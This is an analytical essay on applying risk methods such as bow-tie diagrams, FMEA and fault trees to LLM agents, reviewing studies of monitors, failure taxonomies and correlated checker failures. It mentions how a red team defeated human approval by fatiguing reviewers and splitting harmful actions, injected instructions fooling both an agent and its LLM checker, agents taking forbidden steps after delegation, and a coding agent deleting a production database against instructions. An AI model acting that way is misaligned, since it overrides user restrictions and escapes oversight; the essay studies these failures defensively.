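| Side | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The agent reads a confidential sales database and then runs a Google search | The agent may never combine those two tools |
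| Left | Someone asks for data they have no right to see | The agent has the same data permissions as its user |
| Left | A request contains personal details | A filter replaces them with dummy data |
| Right | The team cannot tell what the agent did | A record of every step |
| Right | Users lose trust in the product | Traces that show users what information the agent relied on |

The control in the first row stops a harm that takes two steps, each acceptable by itself. The HAZOP of the office agent's "send message" step does not cover such harms. The equivalent rule for the office agent would block outgoing mail for the rest of a task once the agent had opened the redundancy plans.

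Neither control on the right side of the diagram recovers the data. Lee and colleagues group the controls by strategy rather than by side, so their counts do not show how much effort the developers put into limiting damage after a failure.

The steps before the drawing also limited the centre of a bow-tie to risks that were in the catalogue, that the developer considered relevant, and that the team had already acted on. Only three developers chose the principle that covered the effect of agents on jobs, and only one developer included that effect in their list of five.

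Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of broader harms such as job losses and damage to users' privacy. The evidence is more mixed for privacy than for jobs. Sixteen developers listed a leak of personal or confidential information among their five risks. If the appendix lists the risks in rank order, as the quotations suggest, 13 of those 16 put a leak first. One of them explained that clients always worry about sharing details such as ID numbers with outside tools. A privacy risk could evidently rank high when it was also a business problem.

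### The controls they used

Lee and colleagues sort the controls into five strategies:

| Strategy | Control | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the agent | Limits on adaptability | 15 |
| | Limits on tools and surroundings | 8 |
| | Limits on autonomy | 7 |
| | Simpler goals | 5 |
| Reduce errors | Action validation | 14 |
| | Self-correction and retries | 5 |
| | Time or step limits | 3 |
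| Secure data and tools | Filtering of inputs and outputs | 11 |
| | Access control | 9 |
| Prevent misunderstandings with users | Traces, notices and source references | 13 |
| | Help with stating requests | 6 |
| Apply established practice | Software engineering, such as backups and code review | 14 |
| | LLM practice, such as testing several models | 9 |

Action validation means checking that the agent has done a task correctly. One team had a second agent check whether the first agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended. Another team checked each tool's output before passing it to the next service.

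Some controls needed adjusting to the task. A filter that masks every sensitive detail would make a banking agent useless, because customers may need to see a transaction number. Controls that help users state their requests could rewrite those requests. For example, when a user typed a vague instruction to write a policy protecting their data, one product turned it into a sequence of steps before the agent began.

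### Making the product less of an agent

Lee and colleagues describe four characteristics of an agent: it acts with little supervision, works in a complicated environment, pursues complicated goals and adapts to new circumstances. The first four controls in the table each limit one of these characteristics. A developer could mention several of these controls, so the counts are consistent with anywhere from 15 to all 35 developers using at least one.

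A developer of an IT agent described how this happened. The team had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries for Jira, a system for tracking work requests. The agent was more adaptable, but its results were harder to repeat. The developer later described the product as a "predefined workflow", meaning that people had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Other teams gave their agents narrowly defined tools, chose easier problems for them, or required a user's approval before an agent deleted anything.

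Removing an ability from a product can be good engineering. Khlaaf's argument for a defined operating envelope implies that developers should narrow what a product does until they can assess it, and the US Department of Defense prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it. The loss to users depends on which ability the developers remove. Forbidding one combination of tools may affect few users, whereas fixing every step in advance removes the main reason for building an agent. One developer said that the product loses value as the team limits its tools.

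Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. The interviewer asked about trade-offs after every control, which may have increased that number. Some controls also gave the agent more to do. For example, one IT agent checked whether an alert had cleared after its first repair and kept trying if the alert remained. This improved its success at repairs even when its initial diagnosis stayed the same.

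Evidence from outside IBM suggests that limits of this kind are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of practitioners with 20 in-depth case studies, 14 of agents in full use and six of pilots. The version presented at ICML draws on 86 practitioners who worked with deployed systems and reports that 68 per cent of production agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise agents, 50.5 per cent of survey respondents set limits before the agent starts, for example through its configuration.

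Given these figures, IBM's developers are probably not unusual in restricting their agents. The figures do not establish that fear of harm is the reason, since a team might also stop an agent after ten steps because longer runs cost more or fail more often. Supervision also has a drawback. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* observed that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

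### Controls that are themselves LLMs

Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many of the filters, validators and automatic judges were LLMs or agents themselves, so they could respond differently to similar inputs, which was one of the problems they were supposed to catch. One developer said that adding such a control meant "introducing another point of failure".

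Suppose the office agent's developers add a second LLM that reads each covering note and blocks anything indiscreet. In a bow-tie diagram, this control looks the same as a rule in the mail software that compares addresses. But a hidden instruction in an incoming email might fool both the agent and the LLM that checks it, whereas the address rule does not interpret text. The protection the second LLM adds depends on how often it and the agent fail on the same message, which the diagram has no place to record.

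A control can also depend on the agent following instructions. Developers often wrote the agent's rules into its prompt, including rules about which data it could share. Eight of them raised the risk that the agent would break such rules, and one concluded that "the constraints are not really constraints". The ban on combining the sales database with Google has the same weakness if it is only an instruction, and is much stronger if ordinary software blocks the second call.

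An LLM that checks another LLM can still be useful, because it may catch many of the first one's errors. The team with the validator agent knew that the validator had too little training in the product's subject and could not always tell whether an explanation was relevant. This weakness would naturally be recorded as an escalation factor, but the IBM diagrams had only causes, consequences and two kinds of control. The developers instead described such weaknesses when they answered questions about each control. Lee and colleagues suggest that future design documents should state whether a control is agentic.

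### Untested controls and controls that belong to someone else

Thirteen developers said that mature controls for agents did not exist yet. Some teams made actions reversible, but not every action can be undone, and one team could not prepare a backup for every tool. Six developers acknowledged that their controls reduced a risk without removing it. One developer, whose team relied on a disclaimer, called it "a crappy solution".

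Ten developers lacked good ways to assess the risks. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another could not get enough examples from the client's own work. A third doubted that controlled tests would reproduce the unexpected events of live use. Unless a team measures the risk before and after adding a control to its bow-tie, it cannot tell how much the control helps.

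Many controls were also expensive to build and maintain. More developers mentioned engineering costs (22) than any single control. After release, the team had to keep updating its controls as attackers found new methods.

A bow-tie also does not record who can install each control. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team did not consider a priority, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

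This becomes harder when agents from different companies deal with each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. From the first setting to the last, any single organisation has less power over the controls. The paper also identifies who can act on each risk. Writing an owner's name beside each control in a bow-tie would add the same information and show which controls nobody has agreed to provide.

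### First impressions of FMEA and STPA

Before Rismani's FMEA of an image generator, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about FMEA and STPA for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The interviews took place between June and August 2022, when the practitioners had not yet used either technique on their products. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. All had assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems, but they were not experts in safety engineering.

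The interviewer explained each technique in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical method for STPA. The participants then discussed each technique for about ten minutes and considered how they would apply it to a system they had assessed. The interviewer alternated which technique came first.

Participants strongly agreed that both techniques would give useful structure to their work. They had been using literature reviews, brainstorming, software tests and conversations with product teams, without a common definition of risk. Some already knew procedures similar to FMEA. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, but expected it to require more training and more coordination between teams.

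Participants also anticipated several problems that later analysts met in practice. One researcher doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, because the boundaries between functions disappear inside it. Others wondered how either technique would work for an LLM or an image generator with no defined application. A participant worried about scoring likelihood, since one might not know whether a future harm was 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely. Participants were good at naming individual failure modes but unsure that they could ever name them all.

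The strongest doubts were about the companies rather than the techniques. Product teams earned recognition for launching features, and a risk assessment could delay a launch. One product manager thought that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change their incentives. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems. That study, too, identified weak incentives and the industry's pace as obstacles.

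Together, the 2022 and 2026 studies show a gap in responsibility between the people who assess a product and the people who can change it. Many participants in the 2022 study reviewed products from outside the product team, and one pointed out that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on its findings. At IBM, a developer with the technical means to change a product said that regulatory concerns were "not really my concern". A correct hazard analysis could therefore change nothing if a reviewer without that power wrote it for a developer with that attitude.

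Rismani and colleagues also describe a limit of FMEA and STPA that better management would not remove. Either technique might make a system that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but neither can determine whether anyone should automate that classification.

### What the interviews can establish

Both studies rely on what volunteers told researchers, which is good evidence that certain problems and controls exist. For example, if a developer describes a validator agent that cannot judge what it is meant to check, at least one team probably has that problem, and a researcher testing the product from outside might never discover it.

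The counts are much weaker evidence of how common anything is. Nine IBM developers mentioned access control, but the other 26 products may have had it too. Each developer drew a bow-tie for only one risk, and someone who drew one for repeated, unnecessary actions had little reason to mention data permissions. The same applies to the seven who mentioned limits on autonomy.

The IBM sample probably overstates how much attention developers pay to risk, since the researchers recruited only people who had already worked on it. IBM also had an AI ethics board and software for governing its AI products, which a small company might lack. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM, although they developed their categories with colleagues who did not. The 2022 participants came from more companies, but mostly from large multinationals in North America. They had only just heard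 about the techniques, so their approval doesn't show that they could carry them out.

In the IBM study, Lee and colleagues used a bow-tie diagram to organise interviews with teams about the controls they had already applied. The study did not test whether bow-ties make agents safer, because it did not compare the diagram with a plain list of questions or follow the products afterwards. A test would give some teams a bow-tie and others a checklist, then compare the missing controls each group found and the failures that remained after the teams added them.

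## Failure lists and severity ratings tested on agent runs

Interviews capture only what developers remember and choose to mention, whereas a recorded run, often called a trace, includes all of an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that developers should base their testing on traces, because any agent can produce them and many failures are visible only there. For example, the office agent might send the right file after opening ten confidential folders it did not need, and only the trace would show that it had opened them.

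Some researchers have used records of agent runs to list failure modes, a task an FMEA team would normally do in a meeting. Others have used them to test whether severity ratings identify the failures that matter.

### Three lists and their sources

The best-known list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers systems in which several agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it from 150 traces with help from expert human annotators. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: problems with the system's design, such as an agent repeating a step; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and missing or incorrect checks of the work.

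Cemri and colleagues report that agreement between annotators rose from a kappa of 0.24 in the first round to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The labels therefore became consistent only after the annotators had worked on them together. The researchers then built an LLM judge to apply the labels to more traces. Their published dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks and five LLMs.

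Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied bug reports and fixes rather than agent runs. They collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted fixes from 40 popular open-source projects, and derived 34 types of fault from a random sample of 385. The most common root cause, at 28.0 per cent, was a mismatch in data format, where one part of the system produces data in a form that another part cannot use. The second most common, at 21.9 per cent, was changes in outside software that the agent depends on.

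They also surveyed 145 practitioners, of whom 83.8 per cent said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Others pointed to gaps, such as errors of meaning and poor coordination between agents. The result is encouraging, but it only measures whether practitioners recognised faults they remembered in the list. Developers can usually fit a remembered fault into one of the 34 types, and they cannot report faults that nobody noticed.

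Microsoft's list began much more like a classical FMEA. According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), its AI red team worked with colleagues across the company to conduct "a failure mode and effects analysis" of existing agents and agents they expected in future. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes this first version as largely forward-looking. It drew on interviews, joint sessions to work out possible attacks, and some early operational experience.

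The red team then spent a year attacking deployed agents. The attacks confirmed some of the list's predictions, falsified others and led the team to add seven failure modes. This is a rare case of people checking a failure list against later evidence, although the announcement does not specify which predictions failed or how many. One confirmed prediction from the first version was the bypassing of human approval, which became the failure that the red team exploited most consistently.

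### How far the lists agree

The three lists overlap less than one might expect, partly because they describe different levels of the same event. Suppose the office agent sends the auditor the same reminder twenty times. An annotator using MAST would record the behaviour as a repeated step. Shah and colleagues would look for the software fault behind it, perhaps a wrong stopping condition. Microsoft's red team would want to know whether an outsider could cause it. The same difficulty arose in NASA's fuel valve example, where what one engineer called a failure mode, another called a cause. A team that merged the three lists without choosing a level would count one problem several times.

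The lists also differ in scope. Cemri and colleagues deliberately left security and efficiency out of MAST, while attacks make up much of Microsoft's list.

Lists of behaviour resemble one another more closely. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten failure modes, including repeated steps, stopping too early and not following instructions, all of which have close equivalents in MAST. This overlap is only weak confirmation, because Bi and colleagues consulted MAST when writing their list.

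Even a good list of failures depends on the systems it was drawn from. The agents in MAST's traces shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's 14 modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise in that setting. Other failures, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability, have no equivalent in MAST.

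### What past runs leave out

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how many runs it takes to fill a list. The researchers found 26 specific failure modes in 3,211 failed runs. They then drew smaller random samples and counted how many of the 26 each sample contained:

| Failed runs in the sample | Average share of the 26 modes found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
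| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty runs were enough to find every broad category of failure. The specific modes that took longest to appear included misreading a tool's output and agreeing too readily with others.

Simple arithmetic explains the slow finish. If a failure mode occurs in a share p of all runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs contain no example of it is

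(1 − p)ⁿ

A failure mode that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about an 86% chance (0.999¹⁵⁰) of being absent from 150 traces and about a 19% chance of being absent from 1,642. But MAST's larger dataset helps less than this suggests, because the LLM judge marked each trace for the 14 existing modes. A fifteenth mode could be present without a label.

The 100 per cent in the table also covers only the failure modes that appeared in 3,211 runs, and nobody knows how many more would appear in the next 3,211. A rare failure can still be serious. If an office agent sends the redundancy plans to a journalist once in 5,000 tasks, that could do more damage than all its repeated reminders.

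Failure lists omit some failures because of how researchers choose their material. Shah and colleagues' sample contains only faults that were reported and resolved. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. The manager who uses the office agent to intimidate 300 employees would not appear in such a sample, because the software had no fault to fix. Past runs also contain no failures of tools that did not exist at the time. Microsoft added a failure mode for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the 2025 list did not cover them specifically.

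Traces, unlike meetings, let researchers compare failed runs with successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) does this with MAST. Agents running Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs, but also in 59 per cent of successful ones, so some repetition may just be part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checking of results was much more strongly associated with failure, occurring in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Experts in a meeting might have given these two failure modes the same priority.

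### Sorting an audit agent's alerts by severity

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether FMEA severity levels could establish which of a running agent's failures need attention first, which a list of failure modes does not do. Monitoring software raised alerts about the agent's work, and fixed rules used each alert's severity to decide whether a person should investigate it.

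The agent performed an audit procedure that looks for debts a company has failed to record. The researchers could not use clients' financial records, so they generated 120 bundles of ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, each for a different fictional manufacturer. They put one error into each of 100 bundles. The errors were of five types, including wrong totals, mismatched quantities and dates out of sequence, each at four levels of difficulty. The agent processed these 100 bundles both with and without the error, and the other 20 only without one, for a total of 220 runs.

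The researchers knew beforehand that the agent had two integration defects (faults in how its parts were connected). The agent identified each document's type but never sent it to later stages, so the data extraction stage treated every document as an invoice. The stage meant to compare related documents received none, and it passed every document.

Eight monitors examined the records of the agent's processing. The severity levels came from the US Department of Defense's standard. "Catastrophic" and "critical" alerts would go to a person, while "marginal" and "negligible" ones would not. The monitors produced 10,453 alerts:

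| What the monitors flagged | Alerts | Severity | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted data without support in the document | 10,057 | Marginal | Automated tracking |
| Other anomalies within a run | 79 | Marginal | Automated tracking |
| Unusual timing of the processing stages | 74 | Marginal | Automated tracking |
| Extraction less complete than in other runs | 23 | Critical | Human investigation |
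| Fewer documents processed than declared | 220 | Critical | Human investigation |

The rules sent 10,210 marginal alerts to automated tracking and 243 critical alerts to people. Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in the alerts that analysts have to examine.

The reduction looks much less impressive because a mistake in the test caused the 220 alerts about missing documents, one per run. The simulator counted hidden files that Apple's operating system creates, so it declared 20 documents in each bundle when there were ten. Boston and colleagues disclose this and calculate that, without the monitor that raised these alerts, people would have had 23 alerts to investigate out of 10,233.

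The agent's main defect, which appeared in every run, was that it treated all documents as invoices. This caused the 10,057 alerts in the first row, about 46 per run. Each alert was rated marginal, so under the rules they all went to automated tracking. Anyone who followed the rules would have investigated a fault in the simulator 220 times and never looked at this defect.

An engineer who looked at the totals would probably have noticed 46 nearly identical alerts in every run. Boston and colleagues measure this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of alerts per run by the mean. A value near zero suggests a fault built into the system, while a high value suggests a problem that depends on the run. The value is 1.0 / 45.7, or about 0.02, for the invoice defect and 0.55 / 0.44, or 1.25, for the alerts based on comparisons between runs. But the alerts about missing documents had a value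 of exactly zero, so regularity cannot show whether the fault lies in the agent or in the test.

The "marginal" rating was also questionable. On the researchers' scale, marginal failures leave results "degraded but usable", while critical ones produce materially wrong results or miss significant findings. An audit agent that reads bank statements as invoices and never finds an error fits the critical category better. The marginal rating makes sense only if each alert is judged on its own, since one badly extracted field may do little harm. An FMEA team would have written one row for the underlying defect and rated its effect on the whole audit.

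Rating frequency would also have helped. The full method rates probability and exposure along with severity, but the experiment used only severity because the researchers had no deployment data for the other two. Under OpenAI's risk index for Codex, the company must stop operations even for a hazard of the third severity level if it is "frequent".

### Why the injected errors left no trace

Across the 100 pairs, runs with injected errors and clean runs produced indistinguishable patterns of alerts, although Boston and colleagues had expected the variation in alerts to tell them apart. The agent itself reported no findings for any document.

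They think the integration defects masked the errors. When the agent looked for invoice fields in a bank statement, it triggered the same alerts whether or not the statement contained a wrong date. The comparison stage could not catch a mismatched quantity because it had nothing to compare. They expect a defect that affects only some inputs, such as one that cuts off long documents, to hide errors only on those inputs.

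This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out that the monitors might have missed the errors even if the agent had been working properly. They measured things like completeness, confidence and processing time, and a working agent might process an invoice with a wrong total just as completely and quickly as a correct one. Repairing the agent and repeating the 220 runs would show which explanation is right. Boston and colleagues hypothesize that the 46 alerts per run would then fall to nearly zero and that errors would become detectable.

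Under either explanation, the null result is a warning to developers that a monitor may show nothing unusual only because it cannot detect the errors in question.

The experiment tested only one immature agent on one audit procedure, using synthetic documents. The researchers already knew about the two defects, so the study does not show that the monitors would help someone unaware of the defects find them. None of the monitors used an LLM, although LLM judges are standard in real products. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company active in this area, so they have an interest in showing that such monitoring is valuable. To their credit, the researchers published both the failed hypothesis and the simulator's mistake. But they did not ask auditors to rate the alerts independently, so it is unclear whether the rules that cut reading 43-fold select the right material.

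### Severity ratings from an LLM judge

Fixed severity levels ignore the circumstances of each failure, but an LLM can read the whole trace and rate how severe the failure was. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o this way in their study of 15 models, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

The judge first checks the trace against a list of constraints. For a customer-service agent, these include verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. It also looks for errors and scores the severity of each from 0 to 10. Its instructions give examples for each range and tell it to consider the context, since deleting a test table is less serious than deleting a real one. The researchers then convert the scores into three weights:

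| Judge's score | Examples from the instructions | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 5.5 | Wrong output; repeated failures | Low | 0.25 |
| Above 5.5, up to 8 | Exposure of personal data | Medium | 0.5 |
| Above 8, up to 10 | Loss of data; destructive operations | High | 1 |

Only the worst violation in each task counts. The safety score is 1 minus the risk per task, which follows the same formula that Pan and colleagues give, with these weights as the severities:

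Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Suppose an agent violates a constraint in 10 of 100 tasks, with eight violations rated low, one medium and one high. The average weight is (8 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.35, and the safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.965.

A second agent that destroys data in three tasks and behaves perfectly in the other 97 would score 1 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.97, slightly better than the first, though few companies would prefer it. As with risk priority numbers, the problem is the weights, which make one destroyed database equal to four wrong outputs without any measurement of the harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because they think averaging would hide rare catastrophes, but this example shows that the safety score can hide them too.

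The main safety results come from simulated conversations with airline customers. The newest models had markedly fewer violations than older ones. Most violations had low or moderate severity, and the most common was a wrong charge or refund. Overall reliability, which covers consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose.

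The severity ratings are only as reliable as the LLM judge that assigned them, and Rabanser and colleagues list the judge's reliability among their study's limitations. The judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, while some of the agents it judged ran on models from 2026. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several LLM judges disagreed about which failure had occurred, even though they received identical inputs and definitions of failure. When Bi and colleagues asked LLMs to diagnose failed runs, the best, GPT-5.1, was right only 18.15 per cent of the time. Boston and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges matched human preferences in over 80 per cent of cases, but also favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions.

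None of these figures measures how often severity ratings are wrong. Diagnosing a long run is harder than recognising that a deleted database is serious, and choosing the better of two answers is a different task from both. The trace may also lack the facts that determine the harm. A judge reading the office agent's trace could see that a spreadsheet went to the wrong address, but not whether the recipient was a colleague or a competitor. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than absolute scores, because a judge that is too lenient may be equally lenient with every model.

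Errors in the test can also distort the ratings. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, safety scores improved for almost every agent.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies failure-mode scoring to benchmarks, the standard tests for LLMs. Its method, BenchRisk, counts a benchmark as failing when it misleads someone who relies on the result. The researchers studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations. Each failure mode starts with a severity of up to 1 and a likelihood of 1, and the mitigations lower one or both. For example, the failure mode "developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times" has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk (severity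 times likelihood) drops from 0.8 to 0.24. The severity and the cut in likelihood are both expert judgments. All 26 benchmarks had significant remaining risk in at least one of five areas, and most did poorly on longevity, often because their questions are public and developers can train on them. When five of the researchers separately assessed which mitigations one benchmark had adopted, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 (kappa 0.53). Heather Frase, one of the researchers, also worked on the audit-agent experiment.

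### What controlled tests add to expert tables

The detection score in an FMEA depends on how well the existing controls work. An expert who saw only the audit agent's design would have listed the comparison stage as a control against mismatched quantities, and might have given detection a good score of 3. In the experiment, 40 bundles contained errors that only a comparison between documents could reveal. The agent reported none of these errors, so the score should have been 10.

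Testers can measure how accurately a tool diagnoses failures by injecting known errors into agent runs. Bi and colleagues took runs in which agents had completed their tasks and inserted one failure into each, such as a repeated step or a premature stop, that made the task fail. They therefore knew the type of failure and the step at which it began. On these runs, their own diagnostic tool, which checks a structured record of the run against defined rules, achieved accuracies between 28.38 and 54.13 per cent. A company that planned to list such a tool as a control could use figures like these instead of guessing how well it works.

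The developers of the office agent could test their approval step in the same way. They might give employees 100 drafts to approve, 20 of them addressed to the wrong person, and count how many of those 20 the employees stop. The conditions should resemble real use, because an employee who catches 18 wrong addresses in a quiet test may catch far fewer at the end of a busy day. Microsoft's red team got past human approval by wearing people down with requests and by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

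Injection tests are better at correcting existing rows in a table than at finding missing ones, because someone has to think of an error before injecting it. Bi and colleagues chose their injected failures from their own list of ten. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have exposed several publicised failures before release, including a coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. But they matched the tests to the incidents afterwards, when the failures were already known. Huo and colleagues say that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, so each team has to decide for itself.

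## Fault trees and failures that are not independent

An injection test measures how well a single control works by finding, for example, the share of wrong addresses that employees catch. A fault tree combines several such figures into the probability of an accident. To combine them, the analyst has to decide how much one failure raises the probability of the next. The usual assumption that failures are independent is often badly wrong when LLMs check other LLMs.

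### A fault tree for the office agent

In this example, the top event is "the office agent sends a confidential file to an outsider", and it can happen in two ways. In the first, the agent accepts a bad instruction, such as one hidden in an incoming email. A second LLM that checks outgoing messages then misses the problem, and the employee approves the message. In the second, someone has set a permission wrongly, so a folder where the agent saves files also sends copies to an outside address. The outsider then gets the file without a message that the checker or the employee could review.

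Write I for the accepted instruction, C for the checker's miss, H for the human's miss and P for the wrong permission:

Leak = (I and C and H) or P

The tree has two minimal cut sets, one with three events and one with a single event. The probabilities below are invented, and each is per task:

| | Independent failures | Dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts a bad instruction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
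| Checker then misses it | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Employee then misses it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **First path (product of the three)** | **0.0001** | **0.002** |
| **Wrong permission** | **0.0002** | **0.0002** |
| Total, approximately | 0.0003 | 0.0022 |

If the failures are independent, the wrong permission accounts for two-thirds of the risk, so the developers should start by auditing permissions. If they are dependent, the first path accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk, and even a perfect audit would hardly reduce the total.

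The checker and the employee can have the same average catch rates in both columns, such as 95 per cent of bad messages for the checker and 80 per cent for the employee. But the messages on this path are not typical, because each has already fooled one LLM and may fool another for the same reason. The employee may also read less carefully after seeing that the checker has passed a message.

A little dependence is enough to change the priorities. If the checker missed 10 per cent of these messages instead of 5, the first path would contribute 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, the same as the permission. In the extreme case, where every bad instruction that the agent accepts also gets past the checker and the employee, the first path would contribute 0.01, a hundred times the figure that assumes independence.

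In engineering, a common cause is a condition that produces several failures at once. The storage tank had one when its controller and alarm shared a float sensor, which appeared on the drawing. Two LLMs may share training data or a vulnerability to the same phrasing, and a drawing of the office agent would not show either.

The single-event path occurs in real systems. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to fix a configuration error and wiped a company's production database and all its backups in seconds. The agent had a credential with too much authority, and nobody had to confirm the deletion.

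### Agents that fail on the same tasks

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail together. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the main data, then gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B and handed its work to the second. The second agent ran one of three models for 6,000 tasks each: the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or Gemma 3 12B from another company. Ordinary code, not an LLM judge, checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule.

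The last two columns here follow from their published counts:

| Second agent's model | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Second fails after the first fails | Second fails after the first succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92.0% | 1.4% |
| Same company, smaller model | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97.2% | 20.8% |
| Different company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87.3% | 6.0% |

In the same-model pairs, the second agent failed 37.2 per cent of tasks overall. That figure is nearly useless in a fault tree because the second agent almost always failed after the first had failed and almost never otherwise. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0 per cent of the time.

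Using a different model weakened the association significantly, but most of it remained. Bhardwaj and colleagues had also predicted that a model from a different company would weaken it more than a different model from the same company would. The results did not consistently support this, so a developer can't assume that a checker from another company will be independent.

Part of the effect could come from the handoff, since the second agent has to work with the first one's mistakes. But in two secondary experiments, the agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, and same-model pairs still failed together more than mixed pairs. Some tasks may also be hard for every model. That probably explains part of the association between different models' failures, and changing the model cannot remove that part.

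These were small models that failed more than a third of the time, and the second agent was continuing the work instead of checking it for errors, so the 92 per cent figure doesn't apply to the office agent's tree. In the experiment, multiplying the two rates understated joint failure by a factor of about 2.5. The error can be far larger when failures are rarer. If two components each fail 1 per cent of the time, multiplication gives a joint failure rate of 0.01 per cent, but the actual rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent.

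When failures tend to occur together, backup components give less protection, but tasks that need every agent to succeed fail less often because the failures fall on fewer tasks. In the same-model pairs, at least one agent failed in 40.3 per cent of tasks, compared with the 61.9 per cent expected if their failures were independent. A fault tree that treats such failures as independent therefore underestimates the probability of failure at an AND gate and overestimates it at an OR gate.

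Knowing how often each pair of components succeeds together doesn't determine how often three succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which each of three components succeeds 60 per cent of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5 per cent of the time. These figures are consistent with all three succeeding together 39.2 per cent of the time or only 33.0 per cent. An analyst who fits a standard statistical model gets the first figure even if the second is true, and more pairwise data would narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

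An alternative is to calculate the lowest success rate that fits the measurements. For a system of four agents, this was 24.6 per cent using data on single agents and pairs, and 41.2 per cent after adding data on groups of three. The observed rate was 53.3 per cent. The office agent's developers could more simply send the same planted instructions through the agent, the checker and the employee, and count how many get past all three.

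### Restrictions that disappear in delegation

Failures can also depend on each other because one agent's output often becomes another's instructions. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an LLM agent typically accepts flawed input that a human colleague might question.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a user's restrictions when agents delegate work. It used 600 ordinary office tasks, with no attacker, in which the user asked for some preparation and reserved certain further steps for approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter could also see the tool for faxing it. The researchers ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of equal agents, and with hierarchies in which supervisors delegated work to the agents that held the tools.

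On average across five models, a single agent took a forbidden step in 0.4 per cent of tasks, and the networks of equals did so in 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. The rate was 2.7 per cent for hierarchies with one level of supervisors and 19.8 per cent for those with three. The deeper hierarchies also completed more of the requested work, so a developer who measured only completion would prefer them.

Deeper hierarchies did not lose restrictions more often, and at every depth more than 70 per cent of the losses happened at the first handoff. Agents in deeper hierarchies did, however, act on the loss more often. Xu and colleagues caution that the number of handoffs and tool calls rose with depth, so they cannot attribute the increase to depth alone. The increase also varied greatly by model. The rate for Qwen3.7 Plus rose from 0.8 per cent with one level to 33.5 per cent with three, while the rate for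 GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 1.5 per cent.

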